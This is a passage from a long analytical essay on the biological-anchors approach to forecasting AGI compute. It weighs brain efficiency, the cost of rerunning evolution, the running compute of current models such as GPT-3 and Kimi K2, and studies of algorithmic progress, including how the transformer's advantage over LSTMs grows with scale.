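We can't infer much from either conclusion about how many FLOP a mind needs. The energy a brain uses is the number of operations it performs multiplied by the energy each one takes. The Landauer limit concerns the energy per operation, whereas a compute anchor depends on the number of operations. A brain could use the least possible energy for every operation and still perform a million times more operations than necessary. One commenter made this objection to Cannell, who replied that Yudkowsky had brought up energy himself, as evidence that brains are inefficient in general. That reply is fair. If the brain's hardware turned out to be nearly optimal, Yudkowsky would lose some support for his view of its software,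 but not much, because natural selection strongly favored saving energy, and slow, massively parallel neurons may save energy while requiring extra operations.

An efficient brain would not imply that AGI is difficult to build, either. Kokotajlo argues in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* that evolution tends to produce complex, efficient designs even where simple, inefficient ones would work almost as well for human purposes. A reader of *Brain Efficiency* made the same point about flight. Birds travel a long way per calorie, but fuel is cheap, so a less efficient airplane can cost less to fly and still cross the Atlantic much faster. Likewise, the first AGI might use far more FLOP/s than a brain if FLOP are cheap enough. Yudkowsky's arguments are about the least computation that someone with sufficient knowledge would need. Karnofsky doubts that AGI software built in the next few decades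 will be more than a hundred times as efficient as the brain, whatever is possible in principle.

### Natural and manufactured devices

Cotra bases her ratio of 10 partly on Christiano's comparison of manufactured devices with their natural counterparts, which she also used to adjust the lifetime hypothesis. In her summary, manufactured devices usually take 10 to 1,000 times as much energy to run, and she treats the compute needed to run a model as roughly analogous to that energy.

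The individual comparisons are rough. A dialysis machine averages about 170 watts over a week, while Christiano guesses that a kidney uses about half a watt, so the machine needs about 340 times as much power. For artificial hearts he estimates a factor of 10 to 100. He calculates that solar panels take about 4,000 days to produce as much energy as was used to make them, while the fastest-growing water plants double in half a day. He often estimates the energy needed to make a device by converting its price at five cents per kilowatt-hour, but the price includes wages and profits as well as physical costs.

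Christiano was surprised by how small and consistent the gaps were, but he wanted a more representative sample. He could only compare devices that people had found worth building. The liver, for instance, has many functions that nobody understands well enough to copy, so no device can be fully compared with it. This selection probably makes engineers look more capable than they are.

A more serious problem is that nearly all of these comparisons measure energy, cost or weight. The one closest to thinking compares how much power a V100 chip and a brain each use to perform a given number of FLOP. Christiano estimates that the chip is 10 to 100 times less efficient, but that figure doesn't measure how many FLOP a human-written program needs to do what a brain does with 10¹⁵. Cotra uses a ratio of energies as a ratio of computations, which is close to the step Yudkowsky warns against in his 20-watt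 argument. Her wide error bars allow for much of the error this may introduce, but little evidence supports the center of her range.

### Different searches, similar results

Shimi's point that evolution and research follow different paths is compatible with the reply that researchers borrow from brains, because different searches can reach the same design. If researchers copied the brain completely, their machine would do the same computation as a brain, even if they had found the design in a few decades by reading neuroscience. The brain's FLOP/s would then be a good guide to the compute needed to run the machine, but the computation in evolution would still be a poor guide to the compute needed to find the design.

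Cannell offers some evidence that brains and artificial neural networks end up computing in similar ways. The first layers of networks trained on natural images usually learn to detect the same simple patterns as the first visual area of the human cortex. Mathematicians can explain why, since those patterns are an efficient way to describe natural scenes. Networks trained under brain-like constraints have also developed two separate processing streams, as the visual system has. Cannell takes this as a sign that biological and technological evolution arrive at similar solutions under similar constraints.

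Cannell's best examples all come from vision, and similar solutions can require very different amounts of computation. A reader of *Brain Efficiency* compared his reasoning to saying a fighter jet is like a sparrow because both have wings. Knowing that a flying machine would have wings would not have told anyone in 1900 how much fuel it would burn. The similarities are a reason to doubt that the ratio is a trillion or a trillionth, at least for perception, but we can't tell from them whether it is 10 or 0.001.

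### How much computation a current model uses

Present models offer a more direct test, because anyone who knows a model's size can calculate its running compute. In most language models, each active parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition for every token, a token being a word or part of a word. The running compute is therefore

FLOP/s = 2 × active parameters × tokens per second.

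GPT-3 uses all of its 175 billion parameters on every token, so each token takes 3.5 × 10¹¹ FLOP. Cotra treats about three tokens as one second of human reading. At that pace, GPT-3 uses about 10¹² FLOP/s, a thousandth of Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain.

Some newer models use less. Kimi K2, an open-weight model that Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters but activates only 32 billion of them for each token. That is 6.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per token, or about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s at human reading speed, which is 5,000 times less than 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. At 100 tokens per second, it still uses about 150 times less than 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. The formula leaves out the work of comparing each token with earlier ones, which adds more computation when the text is long.

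Comparing whole tasks may be fairer than comparing a second of reading, since models often write out a great deal of reasoning before they answer. A brain at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s performs 3.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour. If Kimi K2 processes a million tokens to do the same hour's work, it uses 6.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, about 56 times less. If it needs 56 such attempts to get the work right, it uses about as much computation as the brain.

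Models like Kimi K2 can write working programs and solve difficult mathematics problems, which people need years of training to do. So at least some demanding intellectual work seems to take much less running compute than the brain's total. Part of the explanation may be that much of the brain is used for seeing, moving and keeping the body alive, which a text model doesn't do. Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's compute may also be too high, although even his low figure of 10¹³ FLOP/s is about 50 times what Kimi K2 uses at human reading speed.

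However, these models have uneven abilities, and the ones they lack may require a lot of computation. People can learn an unfamiliar job over several months and remember what they learned, and they can handle objects in a room they have never seen. If models acquire such abilities without growing much, Cotra's figure of 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second will prove far too high. A transformative model that used as little computation as Kimi K2 would put her ratio at about 1/5,000 instead of 10, outside the wide range she allowed. If each new ability requires a model ten times larger, her figure could still be about right.

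## Whether biology sets an upper or lower bound on the compute needed

Researchers might be able to estimate how much compute would be enough for AGI without knowing how much it needs. Karnofsky values Cotra's report mainly as an estimate of this upper bound. He agrees that her calculation treats transformative AI as the product of brute-force trial and error on very long tasks, and he thinks developers almost certainly won't build it that way. But if brute force would work, they shouldn't need more compute than it takes.

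This argument for an upper limit, or ceiling, has three premises:

- Some known route to AGI, such as repeating evolution or training a brain-sized network on very long tasks, would work with enough compute.
- Builders who had the compute could supply everything else the route requires, such as data and simulated environments.
- Builders will take this route or one that needs less compute.

The upper bound is uncertain because each of the three premises is only probable. If each has a 90% chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all three are true is about 73%. If one is false, AGI might still take less compute than the upper bound, but the argument no longer gives a reason to expect that.

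The safest premise is that builders will take the cheapest route, though companies try to save money rather than FLOP. They might use more compute than necessary to spend less on researchers, much as deep learning already uses compute in place of knowledge. This could raise the amount of compute the first AGI uses, but not the minimum that would have been enough.

### Whether evolution would succeed again

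People exist, so evolution can produce general intelligence, and Cotra estimates that doing so took about 10⁴¹ FLOP of animal computation. But Shulman and Bostrom (2012) point out in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence* that evolution's success is a single case that people were bound to observe. Whether human-level intelligence evolves on most planets with life or on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, everyone who wonders about it lives on a planet where it did evolve. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because nobody is around to observe the failures.

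If intelligence evolves on one planet in a thousand, producing it by rerunning evolution should take about a thousand attempts, or 10⁴⁴ FLOP using Cotra's figure. If it evolves on one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, no computer anyone could build would be enough.

Philosophers disagree about what we can infer from our own existence in such cases. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the disagreement with an example in which God tosses a fair coin, then creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails. Each person is in a numbered room, and you find that yours is one of the first ten. Under the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were a random choice from all the people who exist. If the coin landed heads, everyone is in the first ten rooms, but if it landed tails, only 1% are, so heads is 100 times as likely as tails. Under the self-indication assumption, you should also favor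 possibilities in which more people exist. This makes tails 100 times as likely before you look at your room number, which cancels the effect of the number and leaves the two equally likely.

The fact that we evolved is no evidence that intelligence evolves easily under the self-sampling assumption, but it is overwhelming evidence under the self-indication assumption, because there would be vastly more observers if intelligence evolved easily. Shulman and Bostrom note that some people may object to drawing such a strong conclusion with so little attention to biology. The self-indication assumption also implies that anyone who assigns any nonzero probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like us must be certain that we live in one.

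Other lineages give better evidence of how easily intelligence evolves than our own does, because we could only be here to study the question if our own ancestors had become intelligent. The last common ancestor of octopuses and humans lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny, wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless developed memory, visual communication and tool use. Crows and elephants, whose lines separated from ours about 300 million and 100 million years ago, also became highly intelligent, so these abilities can't have required extraordinary luck each time.

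Luck might still have played a part before these animals' lineages separated, because they all inherited a nervous system from their common ancestor, and nervous systems seem to have evolved only once. The animals may also have a kind of intelligence that doesn't extend to human level, just as a chess program's methods don't extend to most other tasks.

The timing of evolution also gives a rough idea of how many very unlikely steps intelligence could have required. Suppose each step would normally take much longer than a planet stays habitable. On the rare planets where all the steps happened in time, they would tend to be spaced fairly evenly, with a similar gap between the last step and the end of habitability. Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and may stay habitable for about another billion, which suggests around five such steps. The human and chimpanzee lines separated only about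 6 million years ago, so none of these steps is likely to have happened since. But the spacing would be much the same whether each step normally takes ten billion years or a trillion, so we can't use it to estimate how unlikely the steps were.

Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the evidence rules out many specific ways intelligence could be hard to evolve, but not the general possibility. Much of the luck that evolution may still have needed wouldn't matter to programmers, who don't need a favorable planet or a working cell. Luck would matter if neurons had some subtle property that is essential to intelligence and very hard to discover. That seems less likely now that artificial networks with very simple units can write and recognize objects. Observation selection is therefore a good reason to treat 10⁴¹ FLOP as an uncertain upper bound, but not a strong reason to raise it by many orders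 of magnitude.

### What a second evolution would cost

Shulman and Bostrom made their own estimate of the animal computation. They start with 10¹⁹ insects, give each one the 10⁵ neurons of a fruit fly, and multiply by ten to include other animals. If a simple model of a neuron takes 1,000 FLOP/s, simulating them all for a billion years takes

10²⁵ neurons × 1,000 FLOP/s × 3 × 10¹⁶ seconds = 3 × 10⁴⁴ FLOP.

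More abstract models might take a thousand times less compute, which would bring the total close to Cotra's. The most detailed models considered would take about ten million times more than the simple one. The upper bound therefore depends heavily on how much detail a simulated neuron needs, as do estimates for a single brain.

Researchers could probably avoid much of this computation. Cotra's main reasons are that evolution used larger populations than necessary and that survival is a noisy test of ability. Shulman and Bostrom add that evolution selected mostly for traits other than intelligence, such as immune systems that kept up with parasites. A better brain can also be a disadvantage, because it uses more energy and takes longer to mature. An animal that will probably die young also gains little from being able to learn. Evolution kept producing mutations that had always been lethal,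 and it could get stuck on designs that a programmer would abandon. Researchers could instead give simulated animals a series of gradually harder intelligence tests. Shulman and Bostrom think that avoiding evolution's inefficiencies could reduce the computation by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and they know of no good way to narrow this range.

Animals evolved in the real world, but simulated animals would need a simulated one, which would take a lot of extra compute. Cotra's figure includes only nervous systems, and the limits that Ahuja and Schmidt calculated from sunlight also leave out the seas and forests around the animals. If the simulation had to be accurate down to the smallest particles, it would be infeasible. Robots could use the real world instead, but they would have to live and learn at its pace, so repeating important stages of evolution might take millions of years.

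Shulman and Bostrom doubt that the best environment for evolving intelligence is a close copy of nature. An artificial one could reward abstract reasoning and leave out most of the physics. This is plausible, and programs already learn a lot in simple simulated worlds, but nobody has shown that general intelligence can evolve in one. If it can't evolve there, rerunning evolution could take far more than 10⁴¹ FLOP, even if evolution's success on Earth wasn't lucky.

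### Whether compute is all that is missing

The upper bound also assumes that builders with enough compute could supply everything else AGI requires. Training is difficult to arrange, and Karnofsky acknowledges that a machine may also be unable to learn some tasks even from enormous amounts of trial and error. He expects companies to have strong incentives to solve such problems once compute is plentiful.

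One participant in the online debate argued that money can buy most kinds of data. A company that spends $10 billion on compute for a training run could spend another $1 billion to employ 2,000 professionals for five years, at $100,000 a year each, to build environments and collect examples. Another participant replied that data seems easy to get because researchers mostly attempt tasks for which data is easy to get. GPT-3, for example, could learn from existing text, but it was unclear whether any amount of text would teach a model everything it needs for the hardest work, or how anyone would measure its progress.

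A lack of good algorithms is harder to fix with money. In a comment on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy asked whether a chatbot like Eliza, a 1960s program that gave stock replies, could compete with GPT-3 if someone scaled it up. Mark Xu, another alignment researcher, suggested that every algorithm has a range within which more compute improves its results, and above which more compute helps very little. Xu thinks new algorithms help mainly by extending that range, and that researchers have usually found them soon after the hardware became available.

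Kosoy thought this could justify a biological ceiling. If researchers can discover algorithms at least as good as evolution's by the time they have as much compute as evolution used, they will need no more than that to match its results. But she saw no similar justification for Cotra's estimates based on brain-sized networks. The algorithms of 2020 might stop improving with scale long before networks are that large, and the algorithms that replace them might need very different amounts of compute. The evolution estimate is therefore a safer ceiling, though it is so high that it rules out much less.

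### The forecast that GPT would level off

Yudkowsky's OpenPhil character asked how a calculation could give a soft upper bound on the compute AGI requires and still be uninformative about that requirement. Yudkowsky replied that OpenPhil was assuming its design would work at all, which he thought was probably false. He mostly suspected that if someone enlarged the exact GPT architecture to the size Cotra calculated for a brain and trained it with 2021 methods, its progress would level off "not very far beyond the GPT-3 level." He expected something like GPT-4, which did not yet exist, and not much better.

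Karnofsky didn't expect the exact GPT architecture to produce transformative AI either. But he thought something close to it was a strong contender, given enough compute and decades to improve the designs and training environments. He therefore still regarded Cotra's estimate as a soft upper bound.

Progress did not level off near GPT-3. OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, and later language models can do much that neither GPT-3 nor GPT-4 could, including difficult mathematics. These models are still neural networks that learn by gradient descent, and most of them, like GPT-3, start by learning to predict text. If the forecast was about how far these methods could go, it was wrong. Yudkowsky had made a similar mistake before. In the same essay, he recalls that AlphaGo, AlphaZero, GPT-2 and GPT-3 surprised him after he had argued with the economist Robin Hanson about how well AI designs would generalize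 and scale.

Taken literally, though, the forecast remains untested, because nobody has trained GPT-3's exact design at the size of a brain. That network would have 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, 300 times as many as Kimi K2. Later developers also changed the design. Kimi K2, for example, activates only part of its network for each token, a technique called mixture of experts. Yudkowsky had mentioned this technique as an example of a possible improvement in methods, but he didn't expect it to succeed.

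Developers also added reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and receives a reward for success. Training a model only to imitate text does little to make its answers better than those of the people who wrote the text, but rewarding it for every correct proof can lead it to methods that no one has written down. Some of the progress since GPT-3 may therefore come from training that the forecast excluded, and a model trained only to predict text might have leveled off much earlier.

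Yudkowsky wrote about the loss, which is the average error in the model's predictions. The loss could almost stop falling while the model continued to become much more useful. Suppose a proof contains a thousand words and a model predicts all but one decisive word as well as it ever will. If it learns to predict that word too, its average error hardly changes, but its proofs become correct.

The results since 2021 fit Karnofsky's broader expectation better than Yudkowsky's suspicion. They make it more likely that some large network trained by gradient descent would be enough for AGI, but they don't show how large it would have to be, or whether the methods of 2020 would have been enough without the later changes.

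### Whether an estimate can be both useless and too high

Yudkowsky's claim that Cotra's estimate is too high is harder to defend if he doubts that her method would work, because a method that fails sets no ceiling. He partly conceded this in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* when he separated that claim, which rests on his own model of AI, from his criticism of biological anchors. The revised position is consistent, as a simple calculation shows. Let *p* be the probability that Cotra's method would work at about the cost she estimates, and let *q* be the probability that some other method takes less compute than that if hers fails. Then

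probability that the estimate is too high = *p* + (1 − *p*) × *q*,

if we assume that someone will find at least a slightly cheaper version of any method that works. A person who gives Cotra's method only a 30% chance and sets *q* at 50% should think it 65% likely that her estimate is too high. To be 90% confident, the same person has to set *q* at about 86%. Most of that confidence then comes from *q*, and so from beliefs about methods that nobody has described. Someone who doesn't share Yudkowsky's beliefs about those methods can't get the same confidence from his criticism of biological anchors.

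Kokotajlo avoids the problem. In a comment on the essay, he wrote that 10³⁵ FLOP would probably be enough with the ideas of 2020, and that Cotra gives this about a 50% chance. He can consistently call her estimates too high because he thinks her method would work. He also accepts that they are informative, as his position requires.

### Why the brain is not a floor

The brain can't establish a lower bound on the compute needed, because a single working example shows only that an amount is enough, not that it is necessary. If a brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a machine might still think as well with less. Similarly, if a person takes 10²⁴ FLOP to grow into a competent adult, a machine might still learn as much with less.

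Some tasks need far less computation than the brain uses to do them, so the brain's figure is not a lower bound for every task. A person who takes 30 seconds to multiply two four-digit numbers uses 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP on Carlsmith's central estimate, while a computer needs one. Multiplication is an extreme case because brains didn't evolve to do it, but nobody has proved that general intelligence requires anything close to the computation a brain uses.

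There is even less reason to treat a lifetime's computation as a lower bound for training. Someone who knew the right values for all 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters of a brain-sized network could write them into a computer, using billions of times fewer operations than the 10²⁴ FLOP of a human lifetime. Builders have to train networks because nobody knows those values, so the minimum depends on what builders know rather than on anything about brains.

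It is less clear whether engineers will, in practice, build AGI that uses less computation than the brain. The brain estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would be a practical lower bound only if it were about right and counted only useful computation. AGI would also have to need nearly all of the brain's functions, including control of the body. And researchers would have to fail to find more efficient algorithms than evolution's before they build AGI.

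That last condition is the hardest to defend over a long period. Yudkowsky says he could believe that brain estimates leave out something that takes a lot of computation, such as the chemistry by which synapses change their strength over minutes or hours. He would be astonished to learn that the brain is about as efficient at general intelligence as any algorithm could be. He seems right to treat these differently. Brain estimates could be wrong just because neuroscientists have overlooked something, but the brain's computation is a lower bound only if evolution found nearly the best possible design.

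A softer lower bound is more plausible for the next few decades. If, as Karnofsky expects, software becomes at most a hundred times as efficient as the brain, the bound would be 10¹³ FLOP/s. Kimi K2 already uses less than that, so the bound could only apply to a machine with the full range of human abilities. The minimum of 10²³ FLOP in Cotra's distribution comes from her efficient-markets argument, not from biology.

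### How much a ceiling of 10⁴¹ FLOP rules out

At its top speed, the supercomputer LineShine would take more than 10¹⁵ years to perform 10⁴¹ FLOP, about 100,000 times the age of the universe. Nobody is likely to build AGI by repeating evolution, so the upper bound is useful only if we can learn something from it about methods that need less compute.

In an online exchange about Karnofsky's views, a skeptic said that an evolution estimate of 10⁴³ operations had no bearing on any figure people care about. Another commenter asked the skeptic to imagine not knowing whether AGI was one year away or a thousand, and then learning that in some future year anyone could perform as much computation as all of evolution in a few hours for $1,000. The commenter argued that this would surely make it less likely that AGI would take centuries longer. The skeptic replied that no one had promised such cheap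 compute, and that providing it would probably be harder than building AGI. The other commenter partly agreed, after finding that a computer powered by the entire output of a star might perform about 10⁴³ operations in a year.

An upper bound on the compute needed for AGI may be informative even if nobody can use that much. Another commenter imagined that every government bans training runs more than ten times as large as the biggest so far, and someone then proves that a run a hundred times as large would produce AGI. That run would be illegal, but the proof would make it much more likely that a run within the limit will be enough after some further research. The skeptic accepted this for a tenfold gap, which ordinary improvements often close. But closing a gap of twenty orders of magnitude usually takes an entirely different algorithm, and the compute needed by the old algorithm may be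 no guide to the compute needed by the new one.

The skeptic also asked what would change if the evolution estimate were 10⁶⁰ instead of 10⁴³. One answer is to assume that AGI's compute requirement is equally likely to fall in any order of magnitude between the largest failed attempt and the ceiling. Cotra's figures put these at 10²³ and 10⁴¹ FLOP, so each of the 18 orders of magnitude between them gets a probability of about 5.6%, and the chance that AGI needs less than 10²⁷ FLOP is 22%. With a ceiling of 10⁶⁰, the range would cover 37 orders of magnitude and that chance would be 11%. Raising the ceiling by 19 orders of magnitude therefore only halves the probability that AGI needs an amount of compute companies might soon be able to use.

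Even then, the ceiling has this effect only on someone who knows almost nothing else about what AGI requires. The skeptic objected that the compute needed to rerun evolution is unrelated to how well neural networks improve with size, so someone who expects AGI to come from neural networks should give the ceiling little weight. It matters most to people who would otherwise take requirements like 10⁵⁰ or 10⁶⁰ FLOP seriously, and few people in this dispute do. Yudkowsky already expected AGI to take far less compute than evolution did, and Cotra gave only a 10% chance that repeating evolution would not be enough.

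An upper bound below the evolution estimate would constrain the requirement more, but its premises are less certain. Cotra thinks there is an 80% chance that the compute in her long-horizon hypothesis, which has a median of 10³⁸ FLOP, would be enough. Kokotajlo's figure of 10³⁵ FLOP is six orders of magnitude below the evolution estimate, but Cotra thinks it is about as likely to be too little as to be enough.

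## Whether better algorithms act as a steady discount on compute

Cotra's halving times treat better methods as a discount on compute and leave everything else in the calculation unchanged. Forecasters often express the same idea as

effective compute = physical compute × gain from better algorithms since a base year.

Treating better algorithms as a steady discount on compute works if a new method saves the same factor at every scale. Yudkowsky thinks the most important methods instead let builders get results from large amounts of compute that earlier methods would have wasted. The question of how much compute such methods save may then have no sensible answer. If he is right, a halving time measured on past systems is a poor guide to how far a requirement of 10³⁴ FLOP will fall.

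### Running the discount backward

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky tests the steady discount by applying it to the past. If the compute needed for a fixed result halves every two or three years, methods that are *t* years older should need 2^(*t* ÷ halving time) times as much. He draws three conclusions, which follow from this arithmetic:

- OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in 2019, about two years after researchers introduced the transformer. That is one halving at most, so the methods available before the transformer should match GPT-2 with about twice its compute.
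- DeepMind's AlphaGo beat professional Go players in 2015 and 2016. Going back to 2006 takes nine or ten years, which is three halvings at three years each or four at two and a half. The methods of 2006 should therefore play professional-level Go with 8 to 16 times AlphaGo's compute.
- From 2006 to 2021 is 15 years, or five to six halvings at the same rates. That is a factor of 32 to 64, which Yudkowsky puts at around 50. The methods of 2006 should therefore match any result of 2021 with about fifty times as much compute.

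Yudkowsky finds all of this implausible. In 2006, Geoffrey Hinton and Ruslan Salakhutdinov were only starting to publish a way of training networks with several layers. A dozen layers would still have been too many, and making networks wider helped little, so someone in 2006 with fifty times the compute of a 2021 model would have had no good way to use it. Kosoy raised the same doubt in the comments, asking whether alpha-beta pruning, a classic way of searching through possible moves, could match AlphaGo with any reasonable amount of extra compute.

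Strictly speaking, Cotra makes none of these claims in her report. Her halving times apply to a transformative model after 2020, her main evidence begins in 2012, and she handles breakthroughs separately. One commenter suggested in her defense that the halving time is an average, and that algorithms for some tasks will improve much faster. Cotra replied that a good team could have matched GPT a couple of years earlier with somewhat more compute, and AlphaGo several years earlier with significantly more, though she was unsure of the ratios. She was relying on her definition of a compute requirement, which gives the team two to five years to develop its own ideas, so a team that started in 2017 might have invented the transformer itself.

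That is Cotra's best available reply, but it makes the discount very hard to check, since nobody can measure what an imaginary team would have discovered. She also applied her rates to the next eighty years, so it seems fair to ask how well they would have worked for the previous fifteen. The Go example may be weaker than Yudkowsky thinks. In a 2021 discussion with him and Cotra, Christiano said Yudkowsky was overestimating how big a jump AlphaGo had been.

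Chess allows a cleaner test, because old programs still run on new computers. Christiano commissioned experiments that compared Fritz, which won the World Computer Chess Championship in 1995, with Stockfish 8, released in 2016. The newer software could have won the 1995 championship with about 50 times less compute. That means the compute needed halved every four years or slightly less, a slower rate than any Cotra used. But no practical amount of compute would have brought the older programs to the standard of 2015. The discount was therefore modest for an old result and enormous for a new one. Yudkowsky's test uses results that were new at the time, and a steady discount fits those worst.

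### What researchers have measured since 2020

Cotra based her rates mainly on image classifiers. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, studied the kind of system that now matters most. They used 103 transformers and 127 other language models to fit a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size, training data and year. They found that the compute needed for a fixed loss halves about every eight months, and that better methods made compute about 22,000 times as effective between 2012 and 2023. Cotra's halving times of 2 to 3.5 years would have given a factor of only 9 to 45 over the same period.

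The formula assumes that every lab has equally good methods at any given time. But the labs with the most compute also tend to have the best methods, so gains from scale can be mistaken for gains over time in the fit. Parker Whitfill calculated that correcting for this could make the estimated growth rate as much as nine times slower. Anson Ho, the lead author, calls this objection potentially devastating in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026).

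Another approach is to pick a level of performance and track which model reaches it with the least training compute. This avoids some of the assumptions but leaves very few data points. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. If that monthly gain were extrapolated to a year, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5¹², or more than 200 million.

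Agreement between estimates can also mislead. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three sources whose halving times all fall between six and eight months, but argues that they measure different things. Two concern the cost of training, and the third concerns the cost of running a model, which has fallen mostly because developers train small models on the outputs of large ones (distillation).

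Distillation can also make training look very efficient. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the abilities of the larger model BERT and took about 3% of the compute to train, but that 3% leaves out the compute used to train BERT. Nobody can train the first transformative model by distilling an existing larger one, so savings of this kind shouldn't lower estimates of the compute it will require.

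Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which inventions produced the 22,000-fold gain. They trained small transformers, changed one component at a time, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss. Most changes reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The savings also overlapped. The separate gains, including the gain from switching to the transformer from an older kind of network, multiply to 21.7, but a model with all the changes was only 7.9 times as efficient as one with none. Even after adding published estimates for inventions they had not tested, they could account for less than a hundredfold gain at this small scale.

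Better data may explain part of the remainder. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argued that data explains most of it, and Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the idea by experiment. They took one public model recipe and one public training dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained various combinations with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and scored the models on ten fairly easy sets of questions. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newest data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12 compared with the oldest, while the newest model recipe cut it by a factor of 3.7. Together they cut it by a factor of only about 1.57 per year, or 15 over the six years.

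| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | A transformative model, after 2020 | 1.2 to 1.4 times | 2 to 3.5 years |
| Hernandez and Brown | Image classifiers, 2012 to 2019 | 1.7 times | 16 months |
| Patel and Han | Small language models, 2019 to 2025 | 1.6 times | 18 months |
| Ho and colleagues | Language models, 2012 to 2023 | 2.8 times | 8 months |
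| Epoch AI | Language models, with all stages of training | 10 times (2 to 50) | 4 months (2 to 12) |

Epoch AI's figure is a best guess that Ho says might change, but even the slow end of its 80% range is twice as fast as Cotra's fastest rate. The model recipes in Patel and Han's experiment are an exception. Without the newer data, the recipes improved by 1.24 times per year, a halving time of just over three years, which is well within the range Cotra chose. Her rates might therefore have been about right for better network designs at small scale, but they were much too slow for the combined effect of everything that reduced the compute needed to reach a given performance at the frontier.

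In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander attributes the error to how easy the task was. By 2020, matching the 2012 image classifier was easy, and researchers had already found most of the large savings. Models had far more room to improve on the hardest things they could do. The same was true in chess, where the gain from better software depended on the standard of play the program had to reach.

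### Two curves with different slopes

Gundlach and colleagues found the largest gain when they compared methods across scales. Before the transformer, the leading language models were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read a text one word at a time and carry forward a running summary of it. A transformer can look back at all the earlier words directly. The researchers trained LSTMs and transformers of up to 29 million parameters and found that each type followed a curve of the form

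loss above the minimum = *A* ÷ *C*^α

where *C* is training compute, and the minimum is the error that remains even for a perfect model, because nobody can predict text exactly. The exponent α sets how quickly the loss falls as compute grows. It was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the transformer.

If the two exponents were equal, the curves would be parallel on a graph with logarithmic scales. The LSTM would need the same multiple of the transformer's compute at every level of loss, and a single number would describe the discount. With different exponents, setting the two losses equal gives

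LSTM compute = constant × (transformer compute)^1.39

because 0.093 ÷ 0.067 is 1.39. The transformer's advantage therefore grows as its compute to the power 0.39, or about sixfold for every hundredfold increase. On these fits, an LSTM needs about 15 times as much compute to match a transformer trained with 10¹⁶ FLOP, and about 90 times as much to match one trained with 10¹⁸. Neither number is *the* discount.

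The older network falls further behind as models grow, so the factor of two in Yudkowsky's GPT-2 example looks far too small. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the gap was about 77-fold at the amounts of compute common in 2017. Ho and colleagues had earlier estimated the transformer's contribution at only about 7-fold, still well above two and equal to nearly two years of progress at their average rate.

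Allocating compute better can have a similar effect without a new kind of network. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI recommended putting most of any extra compute into larger models. Two years later, DeepMind researchers working on a model called Chinchilla showed that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion. The two recommendations give almost the same results at the scales OpenAI had tested but diverge at larger ones. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that switching to DeepMind's recommendation reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical scale for notable models in 2023.

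At that scale, their estimate of the total gain since the LSTM is

352 (transformer) × 3.7 (Chinchilla) × 2.6 (everything else) ≈ 3,360.

Measured in orders of magnitude, the two gains that depend on scale make up 88% of the total. With only 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain might be 20-fold, less than the improvement in hardware over a decade. Much of what looks like a steady stream of inventions may therefore be a few inventions that became more valuable as companies bought more chips. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published in August 2026, makes the same point with an earlier version of these figures. In that version, efficiency rose by a factor of 21,400 from 2017 to 2025 as compute grew, but would have risen by a factor of only 155 if compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP.

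The estimated total gain of 3,360 is much less certain than the finding that two scale-dependent changes account for most of it. The largest experiments used tens of thousands of times less compute than the 2023 models to which the estimate applies. If the difference between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the estimate would become 485 or 35,860. Engineers have also spent far more effort tuning transformers than LSTMs at large scale, so a well-tuned LSTM might do better than the researchers' version. But the two changes still accounted for most of the gain in every variation the researchers tried.

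These results mostly support Yudkowsky's account of how progress works. A forecaster in 2016 who measured the discount among LSTMs would have missed the most important change, and one who measured the transformer's advantage on small models would have greatly underestimated it. Patel and Han reach a similar view by a different argument. They think better model designs helped mainly by making larger amounts of compute usable at all, because big training runs tend to become unstable or run out of memory.

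The LSTM's curve kept falling throughout the experiments, which gives Cotra's approach some support. Within that range, the older method could reach the newer one's results by using more compute, so it still makes sense to measure progress in compute, although the amount of extra compute depends on the result.

In Cotra's forecast, a change of slope matters more the higher the requirement is. If someone discovered a method that improved on present ones as much as the transformer improved on the LSTM, the fitted curves imply that a requirement of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, the median of the medium-horizon hypothesis, would fall to about 3 × 10²⁸. That is a millionfold reduction, whereas Cotra capped the reduction for this hypothesis at a factor of 1,000 by 2100. She did let the highest requirements fall furthest, as a change of slope implies, but by much less than this. The example extrapolates the curves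 across some 17 orders of magnitude, so the exact figure is unreliable. But it shows how assuming a constant discount could throw a forecast off by far more than any plausible error in the halving time would.

The dependence on scale also makes further gains harder to predict. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever larger models that all use the same modern design. The models' efficiency grows by about 63% per year when compared with LSTMs, but not at all when compared with slightly simpler transformers. Measured progress since an old baseline can therefore continue for years after researchers stop finding anything new.

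### Mixture-of-experts as a test case

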